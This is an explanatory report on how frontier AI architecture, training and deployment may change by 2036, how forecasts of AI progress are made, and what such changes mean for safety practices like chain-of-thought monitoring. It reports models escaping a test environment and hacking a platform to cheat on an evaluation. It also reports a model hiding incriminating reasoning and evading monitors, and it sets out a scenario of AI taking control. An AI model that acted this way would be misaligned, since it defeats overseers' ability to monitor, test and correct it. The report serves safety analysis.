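# How advanced AI systems may change over the next decade, and what each change would mean for risk

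## What are today's AI systems like, and why does their design matter for risk?

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of late 2026 are large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text one small piece at a time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 series. People use them to answer questions, write software and work through problems in science and mathematics, and companies increasingly connect them to other programs so they can carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

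Nearly all of today's AI systems use the same neural network design, the transformer. Their developers train them largely on human writing, leave them unchanged after release and run them in a small number of data centres. Current safety practices were developed for systems with these features. Companies read the models' written reasoning, test each model before selling it, and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. A change in the design could therefore raise or lower risk even if it made the system no more capable. Several such changes are possible by about 2036.

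Outsiders know more about the general design of today's AI systems than about the details. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 DeepLearning.AI article about Anthropic's newest models, lists their size, architecture and training methods as undisclosed.

### How developers build a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives useful outputs, so nobody writes the rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, early layers pick up simple patterns and deeper layers combine them into more abstract ones. In a network for images, early layers detect edges and deeper layers detect faces.

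Before a transformer processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a fixed stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token's list draw on those of earlier tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. For instance, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", the network has to draw on "keys" and ignore the nearer noun. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

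In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in existing text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average error, over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining can also use synthetic data generated by other models, which Anthropic lists in the system card (a published account of a model's abilities and safety tests) for its June 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

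Post-training then shapes the result into a usable assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people, who compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, or from a program that checks, for example, which of the model's many attempts at a mathematics problem reached the right answer. Human raters reward prose that people like, but an answer-checking program does not score how the model reached its answer. This difference matters for whether the model's reasoning stays readable.

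The model reasons in text because a single pass through its layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Information moves only upward through the layers, so a transformer with 100 layers can perform at most 100 layer-steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. On harder problems, which need more steps, the model writes out intermediate results, called its chain of thought, which are then fed back in at the bottom layer. With 1,000 written tokens, the same model could perform up to about 100,000 layer-steps in sequence.

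In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with contributors from several leading developers, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why reading a model's chain of thought can help with safety. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand it by default. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the readability comes from pretraining on human language, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Korbak and colleagues also accept that a model can do shorter reasoning inside its layers without writing it down, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

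When training ends, the developer freezes the model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements. Information about later events reaches the model only if a person or a program adds it to the input, which can hold a million tokens. Developers continue training, but they release the result as a new version.

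A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a web browser, a file store and a way to run code. Most customers never have a copy of the model and instead send requests to a service that returns answers. All eight November releases in TecAdmin's list, which come from four companies, are available only this way. With open-weight models, by contrast, anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves.

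### One request, step by step

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why her accounting program counts refunds twice, and to fix it. Developers differ in the details, and the steps below combine practices at Anthropic and OpenAI.

1. The request travels to a data centre. Software there joins it to standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any earlier conversation, and cuts the whole into tokens.
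2. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, look for restricted subjects. For Claude Fable 5 these included cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the building of frontier language models. When one of them triggered, Anthropic's own apps passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The refund question should go straight through.
3. The model begins its chain of thought, token by token. It might write that refunds appear in two tables and that the report may be adding up both.
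4. The model writes a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a file to open. The scaffolding opens the file and adds its contents to the input. This loop repeats, perhaps dozens of times, as the agent reads code, edits it, runs a test and reads the error message.
5. A separate system watches for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes such monitoring on all use of tools by outside customers. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can flag a step, and the developer can then block it or examine it more closely.
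6. The fix would overwrite a year of sales records, so the agent stops and asks. OpenAI's advice to developers, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises it, is to have the model make reversible assumptions and keep working, but check in before irreversible actions.
7. The owner agrees, the agent finishes and the developer keeps a record. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had to accept 30 days' retention of their data, as the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted. The weights are exactly as they were before the request. Unless the scaffolding saved some notes, the next job starts from nothing.

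### The kinds of risk, and the practices that meet them

The same shop illustrates the main kinds of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person, as when a thief has an agent break into the shop's accounts. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when the shop's agent deletes genuine sales because it mistakes them for duplicates. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. An agent that disabled its monitor and copied itself elsewhere would be a step in that direction. Wider social harm comes from the use of AI across society, for example if bookkeepers everywhere lose their work or people stop checking AI output.

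The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Some elements of loss of control have since appeared on a small scale. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous...*.

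Current safeguards against these harms depend on six features of the design.

| Design feature | Safety practice that relies on it | What has to hold for the practice to work |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Monitoring of the chain of thought for signs of intent to misbehave | Dangerous reasoning passes through the text, in words that people understand |
| Fixed weights | Testing before release | The model in use is the model that the developer tested |
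| Training on human text | Instructions in ordinary language, and a reading of the model's words much as one reads a person's | The model keeps partly human-like habits and concepts |
| One large training run | Rules triggered by the amount of training compute | Training compute is a fair guide to capability |
| Central hosting | Logging, blocking and withdrawal | Dangerous models run only on machines that the developer or its partners control |
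| The single model as the unit tested | System cards and capability thresholds for each named model | Harm traces back to one model rather than to a combination |

None of these is perfect even now. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The evasion tests were mostly adversarial, so they show that the model can evade monitors but give little idea how often it would do so unprompted. Still, the trend is in the wrong direction. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

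Testing before release has a different weakness, because a fixed model can behave differently in a test than it does at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may miss what a model does as a conversation develops. Companies also use their models internally before they sell them, so a test just before release can come after that use has begun. OpenAI now requires a test of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) before internal use begins.

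Safety training also depends on human text, though less obviously. Anthropic says its post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. This can work only if the model already understands words like "honest" and "harm" roughly as people do, which it probably learned from pretraining on human writing. The rules about training compute have a more obvious problem, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation when the model is used.

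Developers that host their models centrally can restrict access to them, and two did so in 2026. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request before its public launch in July. Neither step would have been possible with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

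OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates two models separately. Astra reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the cheaper Sol did not. But a single model is not always a clear unit to test. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a test of "the model" could mean a test of either product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on unintended messages between agents, which a test of one model alone would miss. Comparing models from different companies is even harder. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that developers often test different things, or run the same test with different tools and settings.

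### Changes in architecture, training and deployment

Changes in architecture, training or deployment could undo the features in the table. A change in architecture alters how the network computes, and a change in training alters the data and rewards that shape the weights. A change in deployment keeps the same weights but alters where the system runs, what tools it has, how long it works unsupervised or how many copies work together.

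More than one kind of change could undermine the practice of monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies two ways readable reasoning could disappear. One is a change in training, through new rewards in reinforcement learning. The other is a change in architecture to latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers without writing text. A company that keeps its architecture unchanged could therefore still lose readable reasoning through changes in training.

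The kinds of change also differ in how easily outsiders can see them and how quickly anyone can reverse them. A new product or tool is almost always public, and a host can withdraw it in a day. Architecture is often a trade secret. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the claim that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth became public through an anonymous source in the press. A model with recurrent depth passes data through the same layers several times before producing the next token. A developer would probably have to train another model or go back to an older one to reverse an architectural choice like this.

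### Google DeepMind's working assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined for illustration as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its first assumption is that the current paradigm will continue, meaning that frontier AI will still come from more computation and data, from learning and search, and from algorithms that use these inputs more efficiently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues assume this partly because they find it the most plausible path and partly because developers can't design safeguards without some idea of what the system will be like.

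They would be wrong if progress within the paradigm stalled before AI became capable of severe harm, or if a different paradigm replaced it.

Shah and colleagues argue against expecting a stall. They say that computation, data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, that all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years, and that more of them will probably keep producing more capable systems. The computation used in the biggest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. Together those rates would multiply effective computation about elevenfold a year. Shah and colleagues rely on an earlier study of four possible bottlenecks (electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a training step takes), which found that a training run 10,000 times the size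 of GPT-4's looked feasible by 2030.

They argue against displacement by pointing to the money and expertise already committed to the present approach, the weak incentive to fund alternatives while it keeps working, and the lack of a mature rival. They also acknowledge one counterargument, that a cheaper method becomes more attractive as training grows more expensive. Some investors evidently agree. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes several well-known researchers who have left frontier companies to build something else. It also finds little hard evidence that the existing approach is about to stop working, so the assumption has held up reasonably well on this point.

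A wrong guess would do more harm if a new paradigm takes over than if progress stalls. If progress stalls, much of DeepMind's plan would no longer be relevant, but there would also be much less danger. Shah and colleagues expect that if a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to reconsider the approach from the ground up.

The assumption rules out less than it may seem to, however, because the definition is so broad. Shah and colleagues' examples of a rival paradigm are uploaded human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning. A model that reasons in hidden numbers, or one that keeps learning after release, would still come from large-scale learning and count as a continuation, yet it would undercut monitoring or pre-release testing. Shah and colleagues notice narrower dependencies in their own plan. Their defence against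 misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities arise in centrally developed frontier models, and could fail if those capabilities came from combining easily copied parts. They also postpone work on goal drift, in which a system's aims shift as it learns in use, because they judge that current models learn too weakly in use for this to be likely without significant changes in architecture.

So DeepMind could be right about the paradigm even if several of the six features disappear. Its evidence about inputs also runs only to 2030, the period for which Shah and colleagues thought they could make reasonably informed estimates. Any forecast from then to 2036 has to rest on looser methods.

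## How do people forecast changes in AI, and how far can the forecasts be trusted?

Most forecasts of AI over the next decade use one of five methods: extending a measured trend, surveying experts, building sets of contrasting scenarios, writing one detailed story of the future, or counting how often breakthroughs came in the past. Nearly all of this work is about capability, meaning what AI systems will be able to do, and much less is about design. A forecast could correctly predict how capable a model will be in 2032 without predicting whether it will reason in readable text or keep learning after release.

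### Extending a trend

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method.

1. METR assembles a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from very short to many hours long.
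2. People with the right expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The same curve also gives an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter.

The curve has roughly the form *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success and about 70 minutes for 80 per cent. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow, so the model sometimes fails short tasks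 and sometimes completes very long ones.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The new estimate was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

This method needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By spring 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, so estimates of their horizons depended on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had affected older models less. It also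 warned that results were becoming more sensitive to choices of analysis. In May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the existing tasks.

Going from completing 16-hour tasks half the time to completing month-long tasks (about 167 hours of work) half the time would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. The forecast date therefore depends on the doubling time.

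| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's rate since 2024) | about 300 days | January 2027 |
| Four months (a common later estimate) | about 410 days | around the end of April 2027 |
| 196 days (METR's rate since 2019) | about 665 days | January 2028 |

All three rates are defensible readings of much the same data, yet they produce forecasts a year apart. An error in the starting horizon would matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast by about five months at four months per doubling.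 One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, has since extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 167 would take about 2.1 doublings, or seven and a half months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026 gives a date in the middle of April 2027, which nearly matches the middle row of the table. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the two calculations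 share a method and many of the same models.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in their time horizons in those years was probably due to the tasks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like a thermometer's degrees. If that is right, claims that progress is exponential or slowing depend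 partly on the scale used.

The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks represent other kinds of work, since they mostly have answers that a program can check, and developers can use the same kind of checking to train models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. For its November update, METR tested models on some work of that kind. Models designed new evaluations for AI, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

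Agents also look less capable in records of real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far short of a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, and finds that projections from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's real figure. Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the field might be as much as ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of about threefold. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23 per cent in March, so agents are improving quickly at real work too, from a lower level.

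Nobody knows how long the present rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January data, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so fast. AI that speeds up AI research would tend to make growth faster. For the next year or two, the trend is a reasonable guide to how AI will perform on the kind of task METR tests, but it is no use for 2036. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the horizon would by then exceed 3,000 years of one person's work, and METR could not realistically time people on tasks that long.

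### Asking experts

Surveys can cover things that nobody has measured, including events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

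These dates are much later than a reader of METR's chart might expect, partly because the system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could do most of the world's software work and still not meet this definition. The experts may also be too cautious. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

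In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term future of AI, ran the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast for the same question had given a 50 per cent chance by 2060.

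The forecast moved 13 years in one year, but the wording of the question made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the forecast for tasks, though the two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. The respondents were experts in building AI systems, but they don't seem to have a settled view of when those systems will reach a given level. A survey is better evidence of how far opinions differ, and which way they are moving, than of the date.

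The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about design, which neither of those headline questions covers. For its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 475 people, mostly academics, answered a question about whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, and 76 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely.

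This is evidence that many researchers expect something new to be necessary, but it gives little indication of what or when. "Current approaches" could mean only a bigger language model, or it could include reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of thought. A respondent who read the phrase narrowly could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected the systems of 2036 to look much like today's. The respondents also answered before any of the models of 2026 existed. Even if all 76 per cent were right, researchers might find the missing idea next year.

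### Building sets of scenarios

Governments often want to test a policy against several possible futures. The UK's Government Office for Science produced a set of AI scenarios for this purpose in 2023. Working with more than 70 experts, it picked five important and highly uncertain factors: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Staff compared every outcome with every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

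The new edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), keeps this framework but separates job losses from adoption, so it now scores six factors, each from one to five. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two, and in the last accelerates sharply until AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office gives no probabilities, and it leaves out any UK government response so that officials can test their own responses.

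The two middle scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, assume that progress comes from scaling existing architectures, more efficient algorithms and better scaffolding. A new architecture matters mainly in Slow Burn, where the limits of current designs help slow progress after 2028 and developers look for fundamentally different architectures during the 2030s. If one succeeds, institutions that have grown used to slow change could be unprepared.

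In these scenarios, more capable systems learn better after release. In the two slow scenarios, systems can adapt in basic ways while in use but retain new skills poorly. In the two middle scenarios, they improve from experience through stored knowledge and fairly regular automated retraining. This is closer to today's practice of releasing new versions than to a model whose weights change as it works. At the top of the office's capability scale, systems learn from their mistakes.

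Because learning after release is part of the capability score, no scenario covers moderately capable AI that learns continually or highly capable AI with frozen weights. These two cases would need different safety practices, since testing before release would work much better on AI with frozen weights.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar method with more factors. CFG began with 25, kept the nine that seemed most relevant to decisions and most independent of one another, and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. It removed many of these and grouped the rest into about ten types. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each, organised by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control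 advanced AI.

CFG's nine factors include agents, automated research, guardrails against misuse, alignment, the contest between the United States and China, and the spread of open-weight models, but none is about how AI systems work inside. The scenarios contain technical detail, but architecture isn't one of the factors that distinguish them. Part of the set has also dated quickly. CFG stopped updating the content in April 2025, and in its Plateau scenario progress levels off by late 2026 for lack of good data, which is hard to reconcile with METR's November results.

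Plateau has not exactly failed, because CFG never claimed that it was likely. The main weakness of the method is that it gives no probabilities, so nobody can score a set of scenarios, and the people who write them get little feedback on their judgement. The choice of scenarios can also mislead readers who treat them as a sample of likely futures. For example, CFG left out the case in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. Its stated reason is that the misuse cases matter more for policy, not that the harmless case is unlikely.

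### Writing one detailed story

A forecast written as a single story is much more open to being proved wrong. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes the years from 2025 to 2027 month by month. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and each generation of its models helps to build the next. The team worked forwards from the situation in April 2025, asking at each stage what would probably happen next, and supported the main steps with separate quantitative forecasts. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI takes control from humanity.

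*AI 2027* is unusually specific about design. In its scenario, OpenBrain's leading model begins training continuously in January 2027, with new weights every day. In March the company adds "neuralese recurrence and memory", a form of latent reasoning. *AI 2027* forecasts that real developers will adopt such a technique by about April 2027. It also allows that they might instead have models write in an artificial language that people can't easily read, which would have much the same effect on safety.

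In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace its scenario forecast, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. That is a respectable result for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction, but the comparison covers only the first few months of the scenario, before its least familiar events.

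Grades of this kind can change quickly. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it had an 80 per cent time horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the steeper of *AI 2027*'s curves reached four hours by the end of that year, and took the gap as strong evidence against the curve. GPT-5.2 reached only about 66 minutes in December, which seemed to confirm that view. Then, by Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, so the curve had been wrong by a few months. The gap has since widened again, and Naam notes that the original forecast has AI completing tasks of several months by now.

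Another measure makes the scenario look too slow. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concludes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI research was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, but Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the public version of METR's assessment. With that much uncertainty, I wouldn't put much weight on a lead of a few months.

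Each detail added to a story makes it more vivid but less likely. If a story depends on ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. So *AI 2027* is more useful as a list of separate claims than as a schedule. Its claims about design also may not slip at the same rate as the rest. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, the new form of reasoning would move from April 2027 to about May 2028. But if the anonymous report about GPT-6 Astra's recurrent depth is correct, a related change has come early.

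### Counting past breakthroughs

Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, disputes the view that dangerous AI is remote because it would need a new paradigm first. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. He then asks how long the next one should take.

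His answer uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *T* years a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. It therefore has a 50 per cent chance of ending within *T* years and a 25 per cent chance of ending within *T*/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of something equally important within three years. Deep learning is 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of a shift of that size within a little over five years. Over ten years, the chances are 53 per cent for an advance as important as the transformer and 38 per cent for one as important as deep learning.

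A more common way to use base rates is to assume that breakthroughs arrive randomly at a steady average rate. If one comes every *m* years on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−10/*m*). The result depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough.

| What to count | Average interval | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All four landmarks since 2010 | 4 years | 92% |
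| The gap between deep learning and the transformer | 7 years | 76% |
| Five landmarks since about 1950 | 15 years | 49% |
| Only deep learning and the transformer, since 1967 | 30 years | 28% |

The formula doesn't help in choosing a row. Someone who treats chain of thought as a new paradigm will get a higher number than someone who considers it a clever use of the transformer. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) divide the same history according to what researchers thought intelligence was. They suspect that benchmark curves cannot show whether the recent acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or only larger budgets.

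The steady rate is doubtful as well. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. If breakthroughs came every seven years on average, the chance of a gap that long would be about 0.2 per cent. Even at one every 15 years, it would be only 6 per cent. The list may leave out some breakthroughs, such as the spread in the 1980s of backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. Or the rate may have risen as the field has grown. Alexander favours the second explanation, and expects AI's own contribution to research to raise the rate further. He acknowledges that the easiest ideas may already have been found, but argues that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this.

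Inventions also take time to have an effect. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. If the next delay is as long, a breakthrough would have to come by 2031 to matter by 2036, and the chances in the middle rows of the table would fall from 76 to 51 per cent and from 49 to 28 per cent. Alexander expects a much shorter delay, because most of those five years were spent building up computing power that companies now have. That seems right for a method that runs well on existing chips and data centres, but less so for one that needs different hardware or new kinds of data.

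Alexander's own account of when companies change course raises a harder problem. He argues that they won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale, but will try the available alternatives if progress stops. If he is right, breakthroughs don't arrive at random, because the chance of a change depends on whether scaling stalls, which can't be inferred from the historical rate.

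The argument still supports Alexander's main point. Anyone who says that general intelligence needs a new paradigm, and that the paradigm is therefore decades away, has to defend the timing separately, because the chance of a new paradigm within ten years is better than one in four even in the lowest row of the table. But the next breakthrough may not be the one that general intelligence requires, if it requires one at all.

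### Forecasting a change of design

Chain-of-thought reasoning arrived in 2024 and appears on METR's chart only as a steeper line. Anyone using the chart could have predicted the next few years of capability fairly well without knowing that models had begun to reason in text, even though much of current safety monitoring depends on that reasoning.

A trend can reveal more about a model's design if it tracks something closer to that design. For example, a model's time horizon when it has to answer without any chain of thought indicates how much hidden reasoning it can do. *Think Fast* extended this trend from data up to April 2026, and its median forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra at 30 minutes on mathematics alone,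 and that its own broader estimate was consistent with this. Astra came out in September 2026, so the forecast level was reached about three years early, only five months after the data ended. A change in how the model computes would explain a jump of that size, though better training might explain some of it. Either way, the break could be seen in the trend only after it had happened.

Surveys could cover AI design much better than they do. For example, they could ask whether any leading developer will sell a model whose weights change during use by 2030, and researchers could later check the answers. Scenarios can include any design, but only if their writers think of it. Of the forecasts discussed here, only *AI 2027* predicts particular changes in particular months, and it places the most important ones in the first half of 2027.

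Base rates can indicate how likely a change is, but not what it will be, and they may be based on the wrong events for assessing risk. Two of the six landmarks on Alexander's list, human feedback and chain of thought, did not replace the transformer. Latent reasoning and learning after release could also arrive without a new paradigm, so losing at least one feature that safety practices depend on is probably more likely than a paradigm shift.

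## Will AI reasoning stop being readable?

Frontier models still write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, but OpenAI's tests show that this text reveals less about its newest models than about earlier ones. Readable reasoning could decline in two ways. Models can get better at reaching answers without writing much down, which has already begun. Developers could also move fully to latent reasoning, replacing the text with internal numbers, but there is no public evidence that any frontier developer has done this.

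### Why text is a bottleneck

At the end of each pass through its layers, a transformer holds a list of thousands of numbers for the current position in the text. It then reduces this list to one token. If the model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, a single token can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits of information. A list of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each could carry 160,000 bits, almost 10,000 times as much.

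That ratio exaggerates the loss, because much of the list is probably redundant. Still, a token can't hold everything useful in the list. The list might represent several possible next moves in a proof, with a different degree of confidence in each, while the token commits the model to one.

After the model picks a token, later positions can still use the other numbers the model computed, through attention. But each layer can use only results from the layers below it. Layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed at earlier positions, while the first layer can use only the tokens themselves. A result from the top of the network can therefore return to the bottom only as a written token, which an overseer can read.

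### Designs that need less text

Opaque serial depth measures how many computing steps a model can take in sequence without passing through readable text. For an ordinary transformer, it is roughly the number of layers. Developers can increase it in three main ways, and the third would hide far more of the model's reasoning than the other two.

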